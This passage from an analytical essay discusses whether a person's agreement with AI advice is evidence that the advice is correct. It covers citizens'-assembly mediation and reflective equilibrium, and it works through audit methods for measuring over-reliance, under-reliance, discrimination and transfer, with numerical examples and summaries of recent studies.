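Separate groups moving towards the same answer would be more impressive. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that they moved in the same direction on five. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

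This would be expected if careful deliberation favoured certain answers, but every group had the same mediator, and slanted statements from it could have had the same effect. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of view, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies normally hear, so its deliberation fell some way short of ideal.

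Naming the system after Habermas may overstate what it does. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. A system that searches for wording everyone will accept can produce agreement without the exchange of reasons that was supposed to make that agreement valuable.

### How much authority agreement deserves

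The best case for relying on agreement begins with respect for the person's values. The parent has to live with the decision and knows things about the family that no advisor does. If reasonable people can weigh career and family differently, advice the parent would reject on reflection is bad advice for them. This is a strong reason to let the parent decide, but a weaker reason to think they decided well, because people are entitled to make choices they later regret.

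The case also rests on the lack of a better judge. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers the complaint that the method doesn't determine which principles to choose by pointing out that nothing can settle the matter without relying on someone's judgement. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is unreliable on the subject because she believes Beth is wrong about related questions, such as whether people have souls. If Ann sets all those questions aside, she has no basis for assessing Beth's moral judgement. A user judging whether an AI is a good moral advisor faces the same problem, and may end up trusting whichever AI already shares their views.

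But even if nobody can judge better than the parent, the parent may judge better at some times than at others. They might think differently after a week, or after hearing an equally good case for refusing the promotion. The order of the arguments can also affect their judgment, though in ideal deliberation it wouldn't. In a real conversation the AI often chooses that order, and in an experiment described earlier, people gave an AI's summary more weight when they read it before other material.

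People also adapt to the advice they take. A parent who accepts the promotion may come to care more about work, and a year later may sincerely say that the AI was right. If the parent would have approved just as much of refusing, this later approval is no evidence for the advice. If correct answers don't depend on what anyone would endorse, adaptation only hides a mistake. The problem is harder if ideal endorsement makes an answer correct, because the advice may have changed what the parent would ideally endorse and so helped to make itself correct. A defender of that view could judge the advice by the values the parent held beforehand, but this would count against advice that taught the parent something about what matters.

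Finally, careful reflection may have more than one stable end point. Rawls did not assume that there was only one equilibrium, and *On the limits of idealized values* lists this indeterminacy among the problems for idealizing subjectivism. Suppose the parent could reflect thoroughly and settle on either accepting or refusing the promotion, without later regret. Their lasting agreement would then be evidence that the AI recommended something they could stand by, but not that it was better than the alternative. That may be good enough for one family. But if millions of parents consult the same model, its tendency to recommend one option could determine which of two acceptable lives most of them choose, and nearly all of them would agree that it had advised them well.

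## Testing whether agreement tracks correctness

An organisation can run an audit to test how well its staff's agreement with an AI tracks correctness. It collects recommendations whose correctness it can establish without asking the people being tested, includes many wrong ones, and counts how many correct and how many wrong recommendations people accept. It also records each person's own answer before they see the AI's. With a chatbot, it does this before the conversation starts, because how the AI frames a question can already shape the person's answer.

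Suppose a firm tests its reviewers on 200 questions with two options each. The AI recommends the right answer to 100 of them and the wrong answer to the other 100. Working alone, the reviewers get 60% right in both groups. They then discuss each recommendation with the AI and give a final answer. To keep the example simple, nobody who agreed with the AI at first changes their mind.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
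|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 60 | 40 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 30 | 30 |
| Disagreed and held firm | 10 | 30 |
| Accepted in the end | 90 | 70 |

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When exactly one of the two is right at first, there are four possible outcomes, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

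- The person switches to a right answer (30 cases in the audit).
- The person switches to a wrong answer (30 cases).
- The person rightly holds firm against a wrong answer (30 cases).
- The person wrongly holds firm against a right answer (10 cases).

*Over-reliance* is giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The reviewers did this in 30 of the 60 cases where they could have (50%). *Under-reliance* is keeping a wrong answer when the AI has offered the right one, which they did in 10 of 40 cases (25%). *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports how often people avoid these errors. Its *relative AI reliance* is the share of useful corrections that people accept (here 75%), and its *relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that people resist when they started out right (here 50%).

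The 100 cases of initial agreement reveal nothing about reliance. In 40 of them, the reviewer had already made the AI's mistake before seeing it, and nobody can tell from the final answer whether the AI had any influence. But an observer who learns only that a reviewer agrees can't set these cases aside. The likelihood ratio of agreement has to include them:

(a + (1 − a) × R) / (1 − b × S)

Here, a is the accuracy of people's first answers when the AI is right, b is their accuracy when the AI is wrong, R is relative AI reliance, and S is relative self-reliance. For the audit, the ratio is (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.9 / 0.7. A report that gives only R and S therefore omits a and b, two of the four values the observer needs.

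Two simpler measures are even less informative. In the audit, the *agreement fraction*, or overall agreement rate, is 80% (160 of 200), and the switch fraction is 60% (60 of the 100 disagreements). Both would be the same if the reviewers had switched to a right answer 40 times and to a wrong one 20 times, but the ratio would be 1.67 instead of 1.29.

### What the audit establishes

The ratio of 1.29 is an estimate from a limited sample. A common way to find its margin of error is to work with its logarithm, which has a standard error of

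√(1/90 − 1/100 + 1/70 − 1/100) ≈ 0.073

This gives a 95% interval of about 1.11 to 1.48. Agreement is probably worth something here, but not much.

To apply the result, the firm needs to know how often the AI is right in everyday use. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would accept 810 of the 900 right ones and 70 of the 100 wrong ones, so an accepted recommendation would be right about 92% of the time. They would reject the other 120, of which 90 would be right, so a rejected recommendation would still be right 75% of the time. With sampling error, the range is about 91% to 93% for accepted recommendations and about 61% to 85% for rejected ones.

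In the audit, 90 of the 160 accepted recommendations were right, or 56%. That figure is low because the firm chose to make half of the recommendations wrong, and reporting it as the reliability of accepted advice would be a mistake. Von Felten and colleagues describe the same mistake, *base rate neglect*, in medicine. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of those screened have cancer, about 7% of the women who test positive have it, though many physicians guess far higher.

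The interval also depends on the 200 judgements being unrelated. If ten reviewers each judged the same 20 recommendations, they would tend to be right or wrong together on the hard ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same recommendation, the interval would widen to about 1.01 to 1.64, which barely excludes 1, the value at which agreement is worthless as evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, and accuracy varied a great deal between cars but hardly at all between people. A firm with a limited budget should therefore usually add more recommendations before adding reviewers.

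### Too much reliance or too little discernment

Reviewers who accept 70% of wrong recommendations might follow the AI too often, or might follow it on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two failings. It defines a person's *reliance level* as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares this with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right. Under this definition, a person over-relies only if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

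Guo and colleagues then imagine a decision-maker who can tell good advice from bad as well as the ideal one, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. The *reliance loss* is how much lower this decision-maker scores than the unconstrained ideal. The *discrimination loss* is how much lower the real people score than this constrained decision-maker, which is what they lose by not telling good advice from bad. They divide both losses by the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could improve on the better of the two alone.

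In the audit, the reviewers and the AI disagreed in 100 cases, and the AI was right in 40 of them. Someone who could always tell which side was right would follow the AI in those 40 cases and get all 100 right. The reviewers followed it in 60 cases and got 60 of the 100 right. If those 60 cases had included all 40 where the AI was right, they would have gotten 80 right. So the reviewers lost 20 correct answers by following the AI too often and another 20 by following it in the wrong cases.

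In everyday use, the same reviewers would rely on the AI too little. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 recommendations would produce 420 disagreements, and the AI would be right in 360 of them. At the audit's rates, the reviewers would follow it in only 300 of the 420. A manager who saw the audit and told them to be more sceptical would make their answers worse.

Nobody has perfect discernment, so calculations like these exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues' main reanalysis of earlier experiments also treats the ideal decision-maker as knowing the answers, though they checked their conclusions with a more modest ideal that only sorts cases into similar groups. In one of those experiments, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission test questions with an AI's help, and suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it explained itself. Guo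 and colleagues found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

*Signal detection theory*, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar separation. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. If H is the rate at which people follow right advice and F the rate at which they follow wrong advice, then

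discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A positive bias means that people tend to reject advice whatever its quality.

People who disagreed with the AI at first switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled the disagreement instead. The second person would have sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Discrimination, calculated from these averages, is similar for the two groups, at 0.43 for people who saw the advice and 0.48 for the second person. But the likelihood ratio for siding with the AI is 1.7 for people who saw the advice and 1.3 for the second person, because when discrimination is similar, agreement is stronger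 evidence from people who agree less often. The likelihood ratio is therefore the right measure for interpreting someone's answer, but a misleading one for comparing people's judgement.

### Measures that researchers use

Many studies do not report enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Only ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance.

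These studies define "over-reliance" in more than one way. About half count every final acceptance of a wrong answer, which would give a rate of 70% in the audit. Others count only cases where the person started with the right answer, which would give 50%. Raees and Papangelis call for a common standard. Until there is one, anyone comparing rates from two studies has to check which cases each one counted.

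People's decisions can become more accurate without their agreement with an AI becoming better evidence that it is right, as happened in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. An AI that was right 75% of the time judged each car's price from photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. But the second group accepted more of both the right verdicts (77.4% instead of 67.8%) and the wrong ones (64.6% instead of 56.2%). Both groups were about 1.2 times as likely to accept a right verdict as a wrong one, so their agreement was equally informative.

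Agreement is harder to score in chatbot conversations than in verdicts on cars. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that a user may accept an AI's argument but not its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of a reply and discard the rest. It suggests tracking how much of the AI's output remains in the user's final text and how the user's position changes from turn to turn. For an audit, it is usually simpler to break a long answer into claims that are each right or wrong and ask people to accept or reject them one at a time.

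### Tests of why people agreed

An audit measures how closely agreement tracks correctness, but not whether people agreed because they understood the argument or because they gave in. Several other tests help distinguish the two. People can understand an argument that looks sound and still reach a wrong answer, so the firm should run each test on both right and wrong recommendations and compare how often people pass.

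In this test, the firm randomly assigns people to advisors who defend opposite answers, as in the persuasion experiments. If the audit had used the same questions for its right and wrong recommendations, at least 60% of people (90 + 70 − 100) would have accepted either answer, by the reasoning used for the trolley advice. The test can't identify these people. It also can't show that they were careless, because a competent advocate can make a reasonable case for a wrong answer.

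If people accept a bare answer as readily as an explained one, the explanation probably did not produce the agreement. Mishra and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the overall verdict raised acceptance of right verdicts from 67.8% to about 72% and of wrong ones from 56.2% to 60%. With or without the explanation, people accepted right verdicts about 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, so the explanations persuaded people without noticeably helping them spot errors. In the experiment with bare hints described earlier, by contrast, conversation helped true answers more than false ones. The comparison can't show that nobody understood the reasons for an answer, since some people who see a bare answer work them out for themselves.

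**Solving the problem afresh.** Some time after the discussion, the person gets the problem again with no AI and no record of the conversation. It helps to change the details so that remembering the answer is not enough. Someone who has only memorised that the ball costs 5 cents will fail when the bat and ball cost $2.30 together and the bat costs $2 more. (The ball now costs 15 cents.)

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help improved school students' performance in mathematics practice but left them worse at working alone afterwards than students who never had it. A version of the AI that guided students largely avoided this harm. Good answers given with the AI's help therefore didn't show that students could produce them alone. But failing to produce an answer alone later doesn't prove that someone never understood it, because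 people forget steps they once followed.

Low effort doesn't prove capitulation either. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* notes that copying spares people the work of finding a general explanation, but its title also reports that seeing what others do can improve understanding.

People who agree because they understand the reasoning should be able to explain why the answer is right and where their own first answer went wrong. But people can repeat the AI's explanation without understanding it, so a harder test is to have them find a faulty step inserted into an argument. Asking people whether they understood can't replace these tests, because people judge their own performance poorly. In a study by He and colleagues, people who overestimated their scores on logic questions relied less on the AI than people who judged themselves accurately.

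The kind of help people get from an AI may affect how well they do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people whose AI explained the current state of the problem tended to do better later on similar problems without it (a correlation of 0.23), while those whose AI supplied the next action tended to do worse (−0.24). Both correlations are weak, and people who already understood the problem may have asked for explanations more often.

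A test of *transfer* gives people a new problem that needs the same idea as an earlier one. Transfer is near if the two problems closely resemble each other and far if they are in different subjects. The test needs a comparison group, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* shows with a hypothetical example. Suppose people who practised with an AI later get 70% of new questions right. If people who practised without AI also get 70%, and people who did not practise get 60%, the AI group has learned something, but no more than practice alone would have taught it.

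Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, found that people usually came to agree with an AI that was right, but became less accurate at judging new items alone. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the truth, and then judged new items without it. When their first judgement was wrong, they changed it after 81% of conversations, and the AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations fell by 15 points between the first session and the last.

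The fall is hard to interpret because there was no group without AI and fatigue may have contributed. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, showed no reliable change. The experiment does show that being talked into right answers did not make people noticeably better at finding them. People can understand the original case and still fail to transfer the idea to a new one. They can also succeed on a new case because they picked up a relevant fact, as the related question after the science debates showed.

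*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes retesting people after about 7 to 14 days. Repeating the original question shows whether they still agree, and asking a new one shows whether they have retained a skill. Lasting agreement is a weak sign of correctness unless agreement with wrong answers fades faster than agreement with right ones, which the firm can find out only by retesting both. Dropouts can also distort the result, because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, of whom 28 left early and another 10 failed attention checks.

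**The strongest opposing case.** After a person agrees with the AI, another advisor presents the best available argument against its answer. Suppose that in the audit, the person still agrees in 80 of the 90 cases where the AI was right and 35 of the 70 where it was wrong. Continued agreement would then have a ratio of 80/35, or about 2.3, and would raise a 90% chance that the AI is right to about 95%. As in a debate, the gain depends on the other advisor recognising the AI's mistakes.

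### When there is no answer key

Many organisations care about questions that nobody can yet answer. The most practical substitute is to test people on similar questions that have been settled. A law firm could test its lawyers on disputes that courts have already decided, then apply the ratio to new disputes. The settled cases need to resemble the new ones in how often the AI errs and how easily people notice its errors. They may not if the model learned the published rulings during training, because it would then make fewer and perhaps odder mistakes on old cases than on new ones.

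The firm can check forecasts against what later happens. It records the person's probability before the discussion, the AI's probability and the person's final probability, then scores all three once the outcome is known. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who moves from 40% to the AI's 70% improves from 0.36 to 0.09 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.16 to 0.49 if it doesn't. If events like this happen 70% of the time, the move lowers the expected score from 0.30 to 0.21. A single outcome can't show whether the move was wise, so the firm needs many forecasts. Even then, it never learns how the options it turned down would have worked out, such as the candidates it didn't hire.

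A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Researchers could ask mathematicians to accept or reject an AI's proofs as written in ordinary prose, then compare their verdicts with the results of formal checking. If a proof passes the formal check, the formal statement is true, and people only have to confirm that it matches the original question. A failed attempt to formalise a proof is less decisive, because a sound argument may be hard to formalise. The proofs that people manage to formalise may also be unusually clear, which would make mathematicians look better at judging proofs than they are.

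For personal advice, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes looking at outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals or maintained their well-being days or weeks later. It suggests that users over-rely on the AI when they rely on it and don't get the outcome they wanted. By that definition, people have over-relied even if the advice was good, the risk was sensible, and they were just unlucky. Averaging over many users reduces the effect of luck, but to show whether the advice helped, you have to compare them with similar people who received different advice.

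### Planted errors and easy questions

An audit must include wrong recommendations, and the quickest way to get them is to write them. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the AI's own (see the comparison of natural and assigned mistakes). Mishra and colleagues used the model's own errors but controlled how common they were. They had GPT-5.1 assess many cars, compared its verdicts with those of three independent experts, and selected 48 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones.

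To collect 100 natural errors from an AI that is right 90% of the time, a firm would have to check about 1,000 recommendations, or about 5,000 if the AI is right 98% of the time. Reviewers who see all these errors together may become warier than they are on an ordinary day. Mixing a few known errors into normal work avoids this, but it slows the audit, and the firm must make sure that nobody acts on the errors.

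Difficulty can mislead an auditor even if all the errors are natural. Suppose that on easy questions, people accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. On hard questions, they can't judge the answer and accept 80% of right and wrong answers alike. If the AI is right on 60% of hard questions, then 60% of the answers they accept are right. A firm that had tested its staff on easy questions would estimate about 83%.

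Existing research gives limited help with this. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, that seven used a simulated AI, and that researchers often leave task difficulty out of their measurements. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* recommends varying the correctness of the advice independently of the difficulty of the question, so that wrong advice doesn't appear only on hard questions. A firm that does this can calculate a ratio for each level of difficulty. It will often have the fewest usable test questions at the hardest level, where its experts disagree about the answers and its staff most want the AI's help.
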